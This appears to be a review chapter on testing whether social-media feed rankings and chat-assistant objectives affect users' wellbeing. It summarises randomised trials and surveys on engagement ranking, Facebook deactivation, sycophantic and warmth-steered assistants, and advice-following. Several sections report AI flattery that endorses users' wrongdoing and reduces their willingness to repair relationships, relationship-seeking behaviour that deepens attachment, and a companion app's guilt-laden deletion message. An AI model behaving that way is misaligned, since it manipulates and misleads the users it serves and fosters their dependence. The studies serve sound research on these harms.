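The quickest comparison is to have users rate individual items. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the roughly twenty tweets in random order and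 said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones, and they rated the political tweets that the ranking chose 0.18 SD lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also made them feel more of every emotion the survey covered: anger by 0.27 SD, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD. The researchers had predicted more happiness and less of the other three because they assumed that people return to a feed that makes them feel good.

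People spend much more time on ranked feeds, but those feeds match what users say they want only slightly better (by 0.06 SD). More use is therefore poor evidence that users think the posts are better.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed made users happier and less angry, sad and anxious. The feed was also less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Its tweets were less hostile towards the user's own side but about as hostile towards her opponents.

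Nobody used the simulated feed. It reordered about twenty tweets that the user had already rated, half of them chosen for engagement, whereas a real platform would have to predict ratings for thousands of tweets. Users also reported their emotional reactions to single tweets during a survey, and those emotions may have faded within hours.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, found no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological feed also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy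 sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The main outcomes concerned politics, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about wellbeing.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They also recorded which feed people had used before, so they could separate the effect of switching the algorithm on from that of switching it off.

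Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and an index of low wellbeing by 0.033 SD. The change in wellbeing could easily be due to chance. Judging by its p-value, the true effect could be anything from an improvement of 0.04 SD to a harm of 0.10 SD. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, switching it off raised the same index by 0.010 SD, with a range from an improvement of 0.03 SD to a harm of 0.05 SD. The study could easily have missed a true effect of 0.05 SD in the smaller group.

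For politics, switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they still followed after it was switched off. Something similar could happen with wellbeing. If a ranked feed has led a user to follow accounts that make her feel inadequate, a chronological feed will still show her those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues warn that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the survey did not record. A company could better measure an objective's effect over a user's whole time on a platform by randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join.

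### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that start conversations between friends and family, and said this was for its users' good. In *Hard Questions* (2017), the company had cited research in which people who interacted on Facebook felt better, especially when they talked with close friends, while broadcasting updates alone was not enough. A change with this aim should be more likely than most to improve wellbeing.

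Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of the new ranking with a holdout group that had kept the old one for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the survey found no difference in general wellbeing. If half of those surveyed belonged to the holdout group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD. If only a tenth did, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.03 SD. It would therefore probably have detected a benefit of 0.05 SD.

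Satisfaction with the product hardly changed. In one test, the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Later results on whether the feed was relevant, or showed people who mattered to the user, were barely significant or not significant. Similarly, when Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change.

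The research behind the change may have been right even though the change did little, because ranking posts by predicted comments also favours arguments. But if the new ranking led people to comment more on their friends' posts, users in the holdout group received some of those comments too, which made the effect look smaller than it was.

### Reordering feeds from outside the company

Until recently, only a platform could test a new ranking on real users. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did so without the platform's cooperation, using a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. The experiment, which *Science* published in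 2025, had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days. The reordering shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so changing the order of posts can affect an attitude quickly.

The most informative of these experiments for wellbeing is larger and much longer. For six months around the 2024 US election, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who had installed their extension. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

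- moving up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that both sides would probably find valuable
- adding news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum

Every group, including the one with the usual ranking, had the same half-second delay on the researchers' server, so that impatience with a slow feed would not be mistaken for an effect of its contents.

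Averaged over the five alternatives, the WHO-5 score changed by −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.019. The data are therefore consistent with effects from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, and the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.05 SD. No single alternative had a significant effect on wellbeing. The effect did not differ significantly by whether users were Democrats, men, or white.

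In the same surveys, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and an index of experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD. The index covers whether people have made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content that is bad for the world. Adding news and challenging stereotypes caused most of the decline. People who read more news will see more that is bad for the world, so part of the decline may reflect better information rather than worse lives. People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, even though the new rankings there ignored engagement.

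The participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, and the extension could not change the feeds on their phones, where most people use social media. A ranking that also covered their phones might have had a larger effect. More importantly, the five alternative rankings aimed to reduce polarisation or inform people about the news. An objective that favoured posts from close friends or stopped recommending videos at midnight could have a different effect on wellbeing, and nobody has yet published such a trial on this scale.

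### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' self-reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who stayed on Facebook. They spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone, became less polarised, and knew less about the news. Four weeks after the experiment ended, they still used Facebook's mobile app 23% less than those who had stayed, according to Stanford's *Tuning out*.

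Whether leaving was good for them depends partly on which account of wellbeing one accepts. A hedonist would probably say it was. Someone who accepts an objective-list theory would count the extra time with friends in favour of leaving and the lost knowledge against it.

The experiment also gave reason to doubt the thinking behind Facebook's 2018 change. Stanford reports that leaving Facebook affected the wellbeing of active and passive users equally. If scrolling did harm and conversation did good, passive users should have gained more from leaving than active users.

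In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the researchers compared them with people who had left for only the first week. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for those who left Facebook and 0.041 SD for those who left Instagram. These gains are roughly 15% to 22% of what an average psychological intervention achieves. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, gives cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness as examples of such interventions.

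Critics have objected to the sample, the questions and the timing. Instagram invited 2.6 million people, of whom 15,585 (0.6%) were in the main analysis. The low response limits how far the result applies to other people, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the researchers assigned people at random after they had agreed to take part. Reason (2025) quotes one critic, Ferguson, who says that the questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety and that we can learn little about ordinary use from the weeks before an election. The questions are good enough to detect a small change in mood, though not to show that leaving prevents illness. The timing is a more serious problem, since the 2018 experiment also ran just before an election and some of the benefit may have come from missing the campaign.

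People may also have felt better because they expected to. Those who deactivated Instagram knew they had done so, and many have heard that it is bad for them. The participants who used the browser extension, however, did not know which ranking they had.

### Why leaving and reordering give different answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's wellbeing is 0 without a platform and −0.06 with its current feed. An experiment that pays her to leave would find a benefit of 0.06, but it wouldn't measure the effect of a different feed, which might put her at −0.05 or +0.10. If the current feed instead put her at +0.06, leaving would harm her and the company could say that its product is good for people, but another feed might still be much better.

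Leaving also changes more than the posts a person sees. It frees up time, and the effect depends on how she uses it, since a student who starts seeing her friends gains more than one who switches to another app. Leaving cuts her off from accounts she would see under any ranking. Because everyone else stays, she may also miss invitations, as in the collective traps described earlier. An experiment on individuals therefore cannot show what would happen if all her friends left together.

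Changing a feed's ranking can also change how much time people spend on it. For example, an experiment that switches users to a chronological feed combines the effect of seeing different posts with the effect of spending less time. To separate these effects, a company could add a third group that keeps the usual ranking but has a daily time limit.

### How to interpret the small effects

The feed experiments that measured wellbeing directly had similar results. In the table, a negative number means lower wellbeing, and the last column gives the effect size that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

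| Change to the feed | Length | Effect on wellbeing | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | 6 months | No difference found | 0.02–0.03 SD |
| X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | −0.033 SD | 0.10 SD |
| X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | −0.010 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Five alternative rankings | 6 months | −0.003 SD | 0.05 SD |

One explanation is that a feed's objective matters little to wellbeing. The changes were large enough to alter what people saw, how long they stayed and, in some cases, what they thought about politics, and the surveys detected some of these effects. Even giving up Facebook or Instagram entirely improved wellbeing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so it would be surprising if reordering the posts did much more for the average user. Tests like Facebook's found no such effect, which is evidence against the claim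 that engagement ranking makes most adults much less happy within a few months.

But a small average effect can matter on a large platform. If wellbeing follows a normal distribution and a new objective raises everyone's by 0.05 SD, the share of people below the level that used to mark the bottom tenth falls from 10% to about 9.15%. With 100 million users, that lifts about 850,000 people above that level. Even an effect of 0.01 SD, which none of these tests could reliably detect, would lift about 175,000.

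The average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Diet videos are harmless to most users but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Suppose a feed lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by 0.5 SD and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is 0.025 SD, and a test on all users would need about 25,000 people per group to detect it. If the company can identify the vulnerable users in advance, it needs only 63 of them per group, whom it could find by screening about 2,500 people. It must choose this subgroup before the test, because searching through twenty subgroups will produce one false positive on average. Earlier depression, age and late-night use seem more promising for identifying vulnerable users than party, sex and race, which Stray and colleagues examined. Cunningham and colleagues found that several platforms often saw large differences in effects between countries,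 ages and levels of use, while others found that most changes affected nearly everyone in proportion.

Slow effects are harder to study. If a feed lowered wellbeing by 0.01 SD a month, the effect after six weeks would be 0.015 SD, and a test would need about 70,000 people per group to detect it. After two years the effect would be 0.24 SD, and fewer than 300 people per group would be enough. No published trial of a ranking change has followed users' wellbeing for that long. But people may get used to a feed, so that an early effect fades, and no existing results suggest that steady growth is more likely than adaptation.

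These experiments have the most difficulty measuring changes that reach everyone at once, such as writers adapting their posts to a new objective, because those changes affect the comparison group too. The best evidence that such changes matter comes from *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), in which Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's gradual spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006. They found that its arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Everyone on a campus gained access at about the same time, so the estimate includes effects on friendships and social comparison that an experiment on scattered individuals would miss. However, Facebook introduced its News Feed only at the end of this period, so the result reflects the arrival of a social network rather than the objective of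 a ranking system.

A platform could imitate this design by randomising whole towns or schools instead of individuals. People in the same place resemble each other and share local events, so each extra person adds less information. If each town has 1,000 participants and living in the same town accounts for 1% of the variation in wellbeing, the study needs eleven times as many people as one that randomises individuals. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD, the platform would need about 69,000 people per group, spread over 69 towns. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily do this, but researchers using a browser extension could hardly do so, because they would have to persuade most of each town to install it.

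## Testing a chat assistant's objective against its users' wellbeing

A feed shows the same posts to many people, so a company can compare how thousands of users reacted to one item. A chat assistant writes each reply for one user, based partly on what she has just told it. If she describes a quarrel with her sister, the assistant has only her side, and probably no other user will get the same reply. She shows her approval during the conversation, by thanking the assistant, pressing the thumbs-up button or asking another question, but the consequences, such as whether she phones her sister, come after it ends.

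Researchers can test an assistant by randomly assigning users to groups and surveying them, much as they test a feed, but this leaves out some of the people the assistant affects. For example, its advice to a user may affect the user's sister, who never agreed to take part in a trial, and nobody will ask her whether the advice was good.

### What ratings of single replies miss

Assistants do well when people judge their replies one at a time. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants. Experts compared advice from language models with the top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth, and were more willing to seek advice from the models again. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

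Such comparisons measure how good the advice looks to a reader. They miss both dependence and the harm of constant reassurance about someone's romantic signals, because these involve changes in the user over many conversations. For example, she may have stopped calling the friend she used to talk to, even though every reply she got was kind and sensible.

A user who is advised to leave her job can't regret leaving until she has left, and by then her thumbs-up may already be in the training data. Even her regret is uncertain evidence about the advice, because she doesn't know how the old job would have turned out. A comparison group can show whether people who got the advice did better on average. Anderson and colleagues list other harms that build up over many conversations, such as entrenched beliefs and a loss of confidence in one's own abilities. In the reports they cite, families describe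 weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and seldom a single catastrophic reply.

A longer trial therefore needs to record several things that a rating leaves out:

- wellbeing, loneliness and contact with other people, before the first conversation, after the last and again some weeks later
- whether users followed the advice and how it turned out
- how long they talked to the assistant and what they told it
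- their ratings of each conversation, to find out whether approval predicts the later results
- who dropped out, and from which group

Records of behaviour matter because users may not notice how they are changing. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's assistant remembered the earlier conversations. These users did not report disclosing more than the others, but an exploratory count of personal disclosures in their messages rose by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 for users whose assistant had no personal information about them.

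A trial that randomly varies how the assistant behaves provides evidence about the training objective, because an objective could reward either behaviour. Comparing people who chat a lot with people who chat a little provides evidence only about the effects of use. The trials below are only indirect evidence about objectives, because the researchers changed the assistants' behaviour through written instructions or by altering a model's internal signals, rather than by training separate models on different objectives.

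### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant for eight rounds. A random half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. They rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these quality ratings would therefore favour the version that made users less willing to repair their relationships.

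The realism of the sycophantic version matters because sycophancy is common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on posts in which Reddit users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. Reddit's verdict is only the majority opinion of people who also heard one side, but they were at least not trying to please the poster.

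The experiment measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so it does not show how many apologies the sycophantic assistant prevented. It also does not show how much of the difference came from flattery, because the comparison version did not endorse users' actions and may have made some of them doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which presented several views without agreeing or disagreeing. In a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but some of the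 earlier effect may have come from the comparison assistant disagreeing with users.

In their main trial, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters. After each one, users of the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than users of the neutral version, and found the conversation more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family.

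They were also less satisfied with their offline social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as understood by them. Mood and other measures of emotional wellbeing did not differ between the versions. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so another trial needs to confirm this result. They also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and the effect may be smaller when people mostly ask about practical matters such as recipes and spreadsheets.

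In a separate test, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Even on a preference account of wellbeing, these choices do not show that flattery was better for them, because they did not meet Hausman's condition of being well informed. They had exchanged only three turns with each version and could not have noticed an effect that takes weeks to appear.

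### Warmth over a month

The best evidence that early approval misleads comes from a trial that varied how warm a model was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal signals at an adjustable strength. At positive strengths, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in building a relationship with the user. At negative strengths, it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and each participant talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

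The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
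| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The advantage in engagement averaged 7.4 points over the month, so a developer who relied on first conversations would overestimate it by about half. The advantage shrank because users tired of the warm versions and grew fonder of the distant ones. Training on comparisons of single replies uses only first impressions.

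Attachment grew even as this enthusiasm faded, though the evidence comes mostly from self-reports. When Kirk and colleagues offered participants extra time to say goodbye to the model, 44% accepted, and the warm and distant groups did not differ significantly. Users were most attached to a moderately warm version, steered at half the maximum strength. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was already as warm as the model steered at 0.28 of the maximum.

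For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while their liking for the model fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues consider a sign of dependency. Because ratings fluctuate, some people would show this pattern by chance whatever model they used. Comparing the randomly assigned groups accounts for this. About one extra person in every 23 showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking model, and about one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

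The trial found no benefit or harm to wellbeing. The likely range for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so four weeks of warmth at this dose had little effect on the average user. For someone who judges wellbeing by how life feels, this is evidence against both the hope that warm assistants help users and the fear that they harm them. The trial better supports the narrower claim that an objective based on early ratings can increase attachment without improving users' lives.

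Kirk and colleagues also randomised the topic, and people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed British politics. The emotional group seems to have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, because it was no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the model only once, while the political group was better off. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, and it would be surprising if discussing politics improved emotional health. Either way, the result concerns what people use an assistant for, which training does not decide.

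### Advice that people followed

A company might reasonably count advice as successful if people act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people representative of the British population. Participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the share was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

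About two weeks later, Luettgau and colleagues asked about wellbeing again and found no lasting gain over people who had only had casual conversations. Whether people follow advice is therefore a poor proxy for whether they benefit from it. The advice may still have been useful, because two weeks may be too short for a new diet or a job application to make a difference, and good advice about one problem may hardly change how a person feels about life in general. People also reported their own compliance, so some may have said they followed the advice to seem consistent. The trial tested the effect of getting advice from one assistant, so it provides little evidence about whether a different objective would have produced better advice.

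Akbulut and colleagues asked users directly about regret in a five-day trial. Their assistants had either no personal information, a memory of earlier conversations, or a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in. Neither personalised version led to significantly more regret about decisions or disclosures than the plain one. Five days is early for users to regret a relationship with an assistant, so this result is reassuring mainly about privacy. With all three versions, users reported feeling closer to the assistant and taking more of its advice as the days went by.

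After the trial, users of the plain and memory versions were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Users of the questionnaire version stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. No group went without an assistant, so the decline could have another cause, such as answering the same questions repeatedly. The difference between versions is better evidence that the assistant had an effect. Users of the questionnaire version ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than users of the plain version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an assistant with a file on its user seems more like a machine and is harder to mistake for a confidant.

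### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published two linked studies of how people use ChatGPT for emotional purposes. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They recruited 2,539 people but only 981 finished, so the results leave out anyone who stopped because the conversations were upsetting or dull.

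On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those assigned a voice version ended up less lonely than those assigned text, with regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. These benefits are small, and holding time constant weakens the evidence for them, because the assigned version changed how long people talked, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. The adjusted comparison therefore matches voice users who talked little for their group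 with text users who talked a lot for theirs, and these may be different sorts of people. The advantages also shrank or disappeared among people who talked longer.

The trial's most widely quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end. This finding is correlational, even though the trial was randomised, because participants chose how much to talk beyond the required five minutes.

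The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Among some 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most showed signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in few or none of their conversations. The top tenth showed these signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Some users showed more of them over time and others fewer, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives had caused the changes.

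Together, the two studies show that usage data can mislead. In a sample of about 400,000 real conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to speak or type, the signs were most common in text. Voice probably seemed more emotional in the usage data because people who wanted to talk about their feelings chose it, or because people typed when they were working. A company that changed its objective based on the usage data could have addressed the wrong problem.

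### Loneliness as cause or effect

Julian De Freitas and colleagues report the most encouraging results. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In the Harvard podcast *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas describes the relief as temporary. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each conversation than before it, but they did not start the next day less lonely than they had started the first.

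He adds that the loneliest people gained the most. Testing this claim requires a comparison with equally lonely people who did something else, because people who score unusually high for loneliness once tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has helped them. Participants also answered the same questions just before and just after talking to the chatbot, and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison with YouTube videos partly addresses this problem, though people may expect less comfort from videos than from a friendly chatbot.

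Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain who took part in the same podcast, thinks that relief which wears off by morning suggests an addictive technology. Fading relief isn't enough to suggest that, since a good dinner also leaves people hungry the next day. Signs of addiction would be that people woke up lonelier as the week went on, or gave up other company to keep chatting, though a week is too short to rule addiction out. De Freitas points out that he tested what the technology can do, and that a commercial app may have other incentives. His results show that a caring chatbot can comfort people for an evening, but not what happens when a company optimises one for return visits.

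Surveys of people who already use companions are less favourable. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship, and people who used it that way reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively. As with feeds, this use could lower wellbeing, or people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek it out.

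Suppose, with invented numbers, that lonely people start at 3.0 on a four-point loneliness scale and chat for an hour a day, while others start at 2.0 and chat for five minutes. If the chatbot lowers or raises the heavy users' loneliness by 0.1, they will score 2.9 or 3.1 in a later survey, still far above the rest. Heavy use would therefore be correlated with loneliness whether the chatbot helped or harmed these users. Fang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. But a participant whose partner left her in the second week would become lonelier and chat more, and adjusting for her initial loneliness cannot account for the breakup.

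There is good evidence that loneliness leads to emotional use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations later, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. The evidence that use causes loneliness is weaker. Loneliness differed very little between people randomly assigned to different versions, and a month with a relationship-seeking model did not measurably change people's social health. However, participants in these trials used the models for only a few minutes a day, and most had not sought out a companion.

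The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes its researchers' analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot or felt anxious when they tried to quit, and some reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. The posts fell into three main patterns: role play, emotional attachment and endless questioning. The researchers looked only for people who described a problem, so the posts are evidence of what such a problem can be like, but not of how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

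When users try to delete their Character.AI account, a message warns them that they will lose "the love we shared". This detail in the UBC account does not depend on anyone's memory. The message directly serves retention, and a company could measure its effect by showing it to a random half of the users who try to delete their account, then asking both halves a month later whether they are glad they kept or deleted it.

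A similar experiment could show whether heavy use makes people lonelier. Assigning lonely people to spend hours a day with an AI companion would be hard to justify, but researchers could offer a random half of existing heavy users a daily time limit, as Allcott and colleagues did for smartphone apps. If those offered the limit became less lonely than the rest, their use had been contributing to their loneliness. If they became lonelier than the rest, the companion had been helping, and a company that reduced its users' time would harm them.

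## Revising an objective to serve users better

When tests show that a product could serve its users better, the company can add terms to the objective, constrain it or replace it. The smallest change to a feed is to add one more prediction to the ranking score. A much larger change, which researchers have proposed for chat assistants, is to judge replies by how users are doing weeks later. Objectives further from engagement can cover more of what matters to users, but they are harder to measure and companies usually have less reason to adopt them.

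### Surveys about single posts

A ranking score built on replies counts an angry reply as much as a grateful one. An item-level survey corrects this by asking the user a direct question, such as whether a post was worth her time. Platforms ask this for a small random sample of users and posts, then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The predicted answer gets its own weight in the ranking score, as the predicted probability of a reply does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. Random sampling helps because a small share of users produce most likes and comments.

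Under X's August weights, the photograph of a friend's baby scored 0.12 and the insult to the user's home town scored 0.17. If the model predicts a 55% chance that the photograph is worth her time and a 45% chance that the insult is, the photograph ranks first when the survey term has a weight above 0.5, which is the weight of a like.

The two predictions are close together because such models predict users' answers only weakly. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and users' answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. If half of all answers are favourable, well-calibrated predictions of this quality will mostly fall between 30% and 70%.

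The correlation is low partly because a user who sees the same question about the same post twice may answer differently, and no model can predict that variation. If repeated answers had a correlation of only 0.5, a correlation of 0.2 with a user's answers would imply one of 0.2/√0.5, or about 0.28, with her settled opinion. Even a weak signal is useful to a feed with thousands of posts to choose from. But several platforms found that the same model's accuracy differed between subjects such as cats and politics, so using a single weight for every subject will give its predictions too much influence on some of them.

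In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other models did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether such models correlate with retention.

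A company can also choose survey questions to get the answers it wants. Teams can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision to demote content. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. If so, the company used the survey to apply a judgment about quality that it had already made.

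### Quality scores

A quality score rates a post the same way for every viewer. It may come from professional raters, a classifier trained on their ratings, or a simple rule, such as how much traffic a linked website gets from elsewhere. The company then adds the score to the ranking formula or subtracts a penalty. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. In 2021, Facebook instead changed the engagement terms in its formula so that predicted comments and shares no longer moved political posts up.

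Quality scores are meant to correct for engagement's tendency to rise as quality falls. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality.

Companies can overestimate the conflict between engagement and quality if they examine only the posts that users saw. Suppose a feed shows only posts whose engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. A post with an engagement score of 2 appears only if its quality score is at least 8, while a post with an engagement score of 9 needs a quality score of only 1. Among the posts shown, quality will fall as engagement rises, even if the two are unrelated among all posts. The workshop participants knew about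 this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict.

The best evidence that quality scores benefit a platform comes from the YouTube and Facebook experiments described earlier, in which ranking by quality reduced use at first but increased it after months or years. Both results concern use, so they support the claim that people return to a better feed, but not that the feed improves their lives. The Facebook experiment also removed many terms at once, so its overall result does not show which of them were worth having.

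The main weakness of a quality score is that it doesn't account for who is watching. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip after a hard day will see less of it because other people consider it trash. Platforms can avoid relying on a single judge by favouring posts that people with opposing views respond to, an approach called bridging-based ranking. A Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those with politically diverse engagement tended to be of much higher quality, with more respectful language. But a post that matters mainly to one group, such as a warning about threats to a local mosque, could score badly under this rule.

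### Limits on harm and on time

When an objective is a weighted sum, enough predicted replies can outweigh any penalty. A limit prevents this by ruling out some results however much engagement they would bring. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

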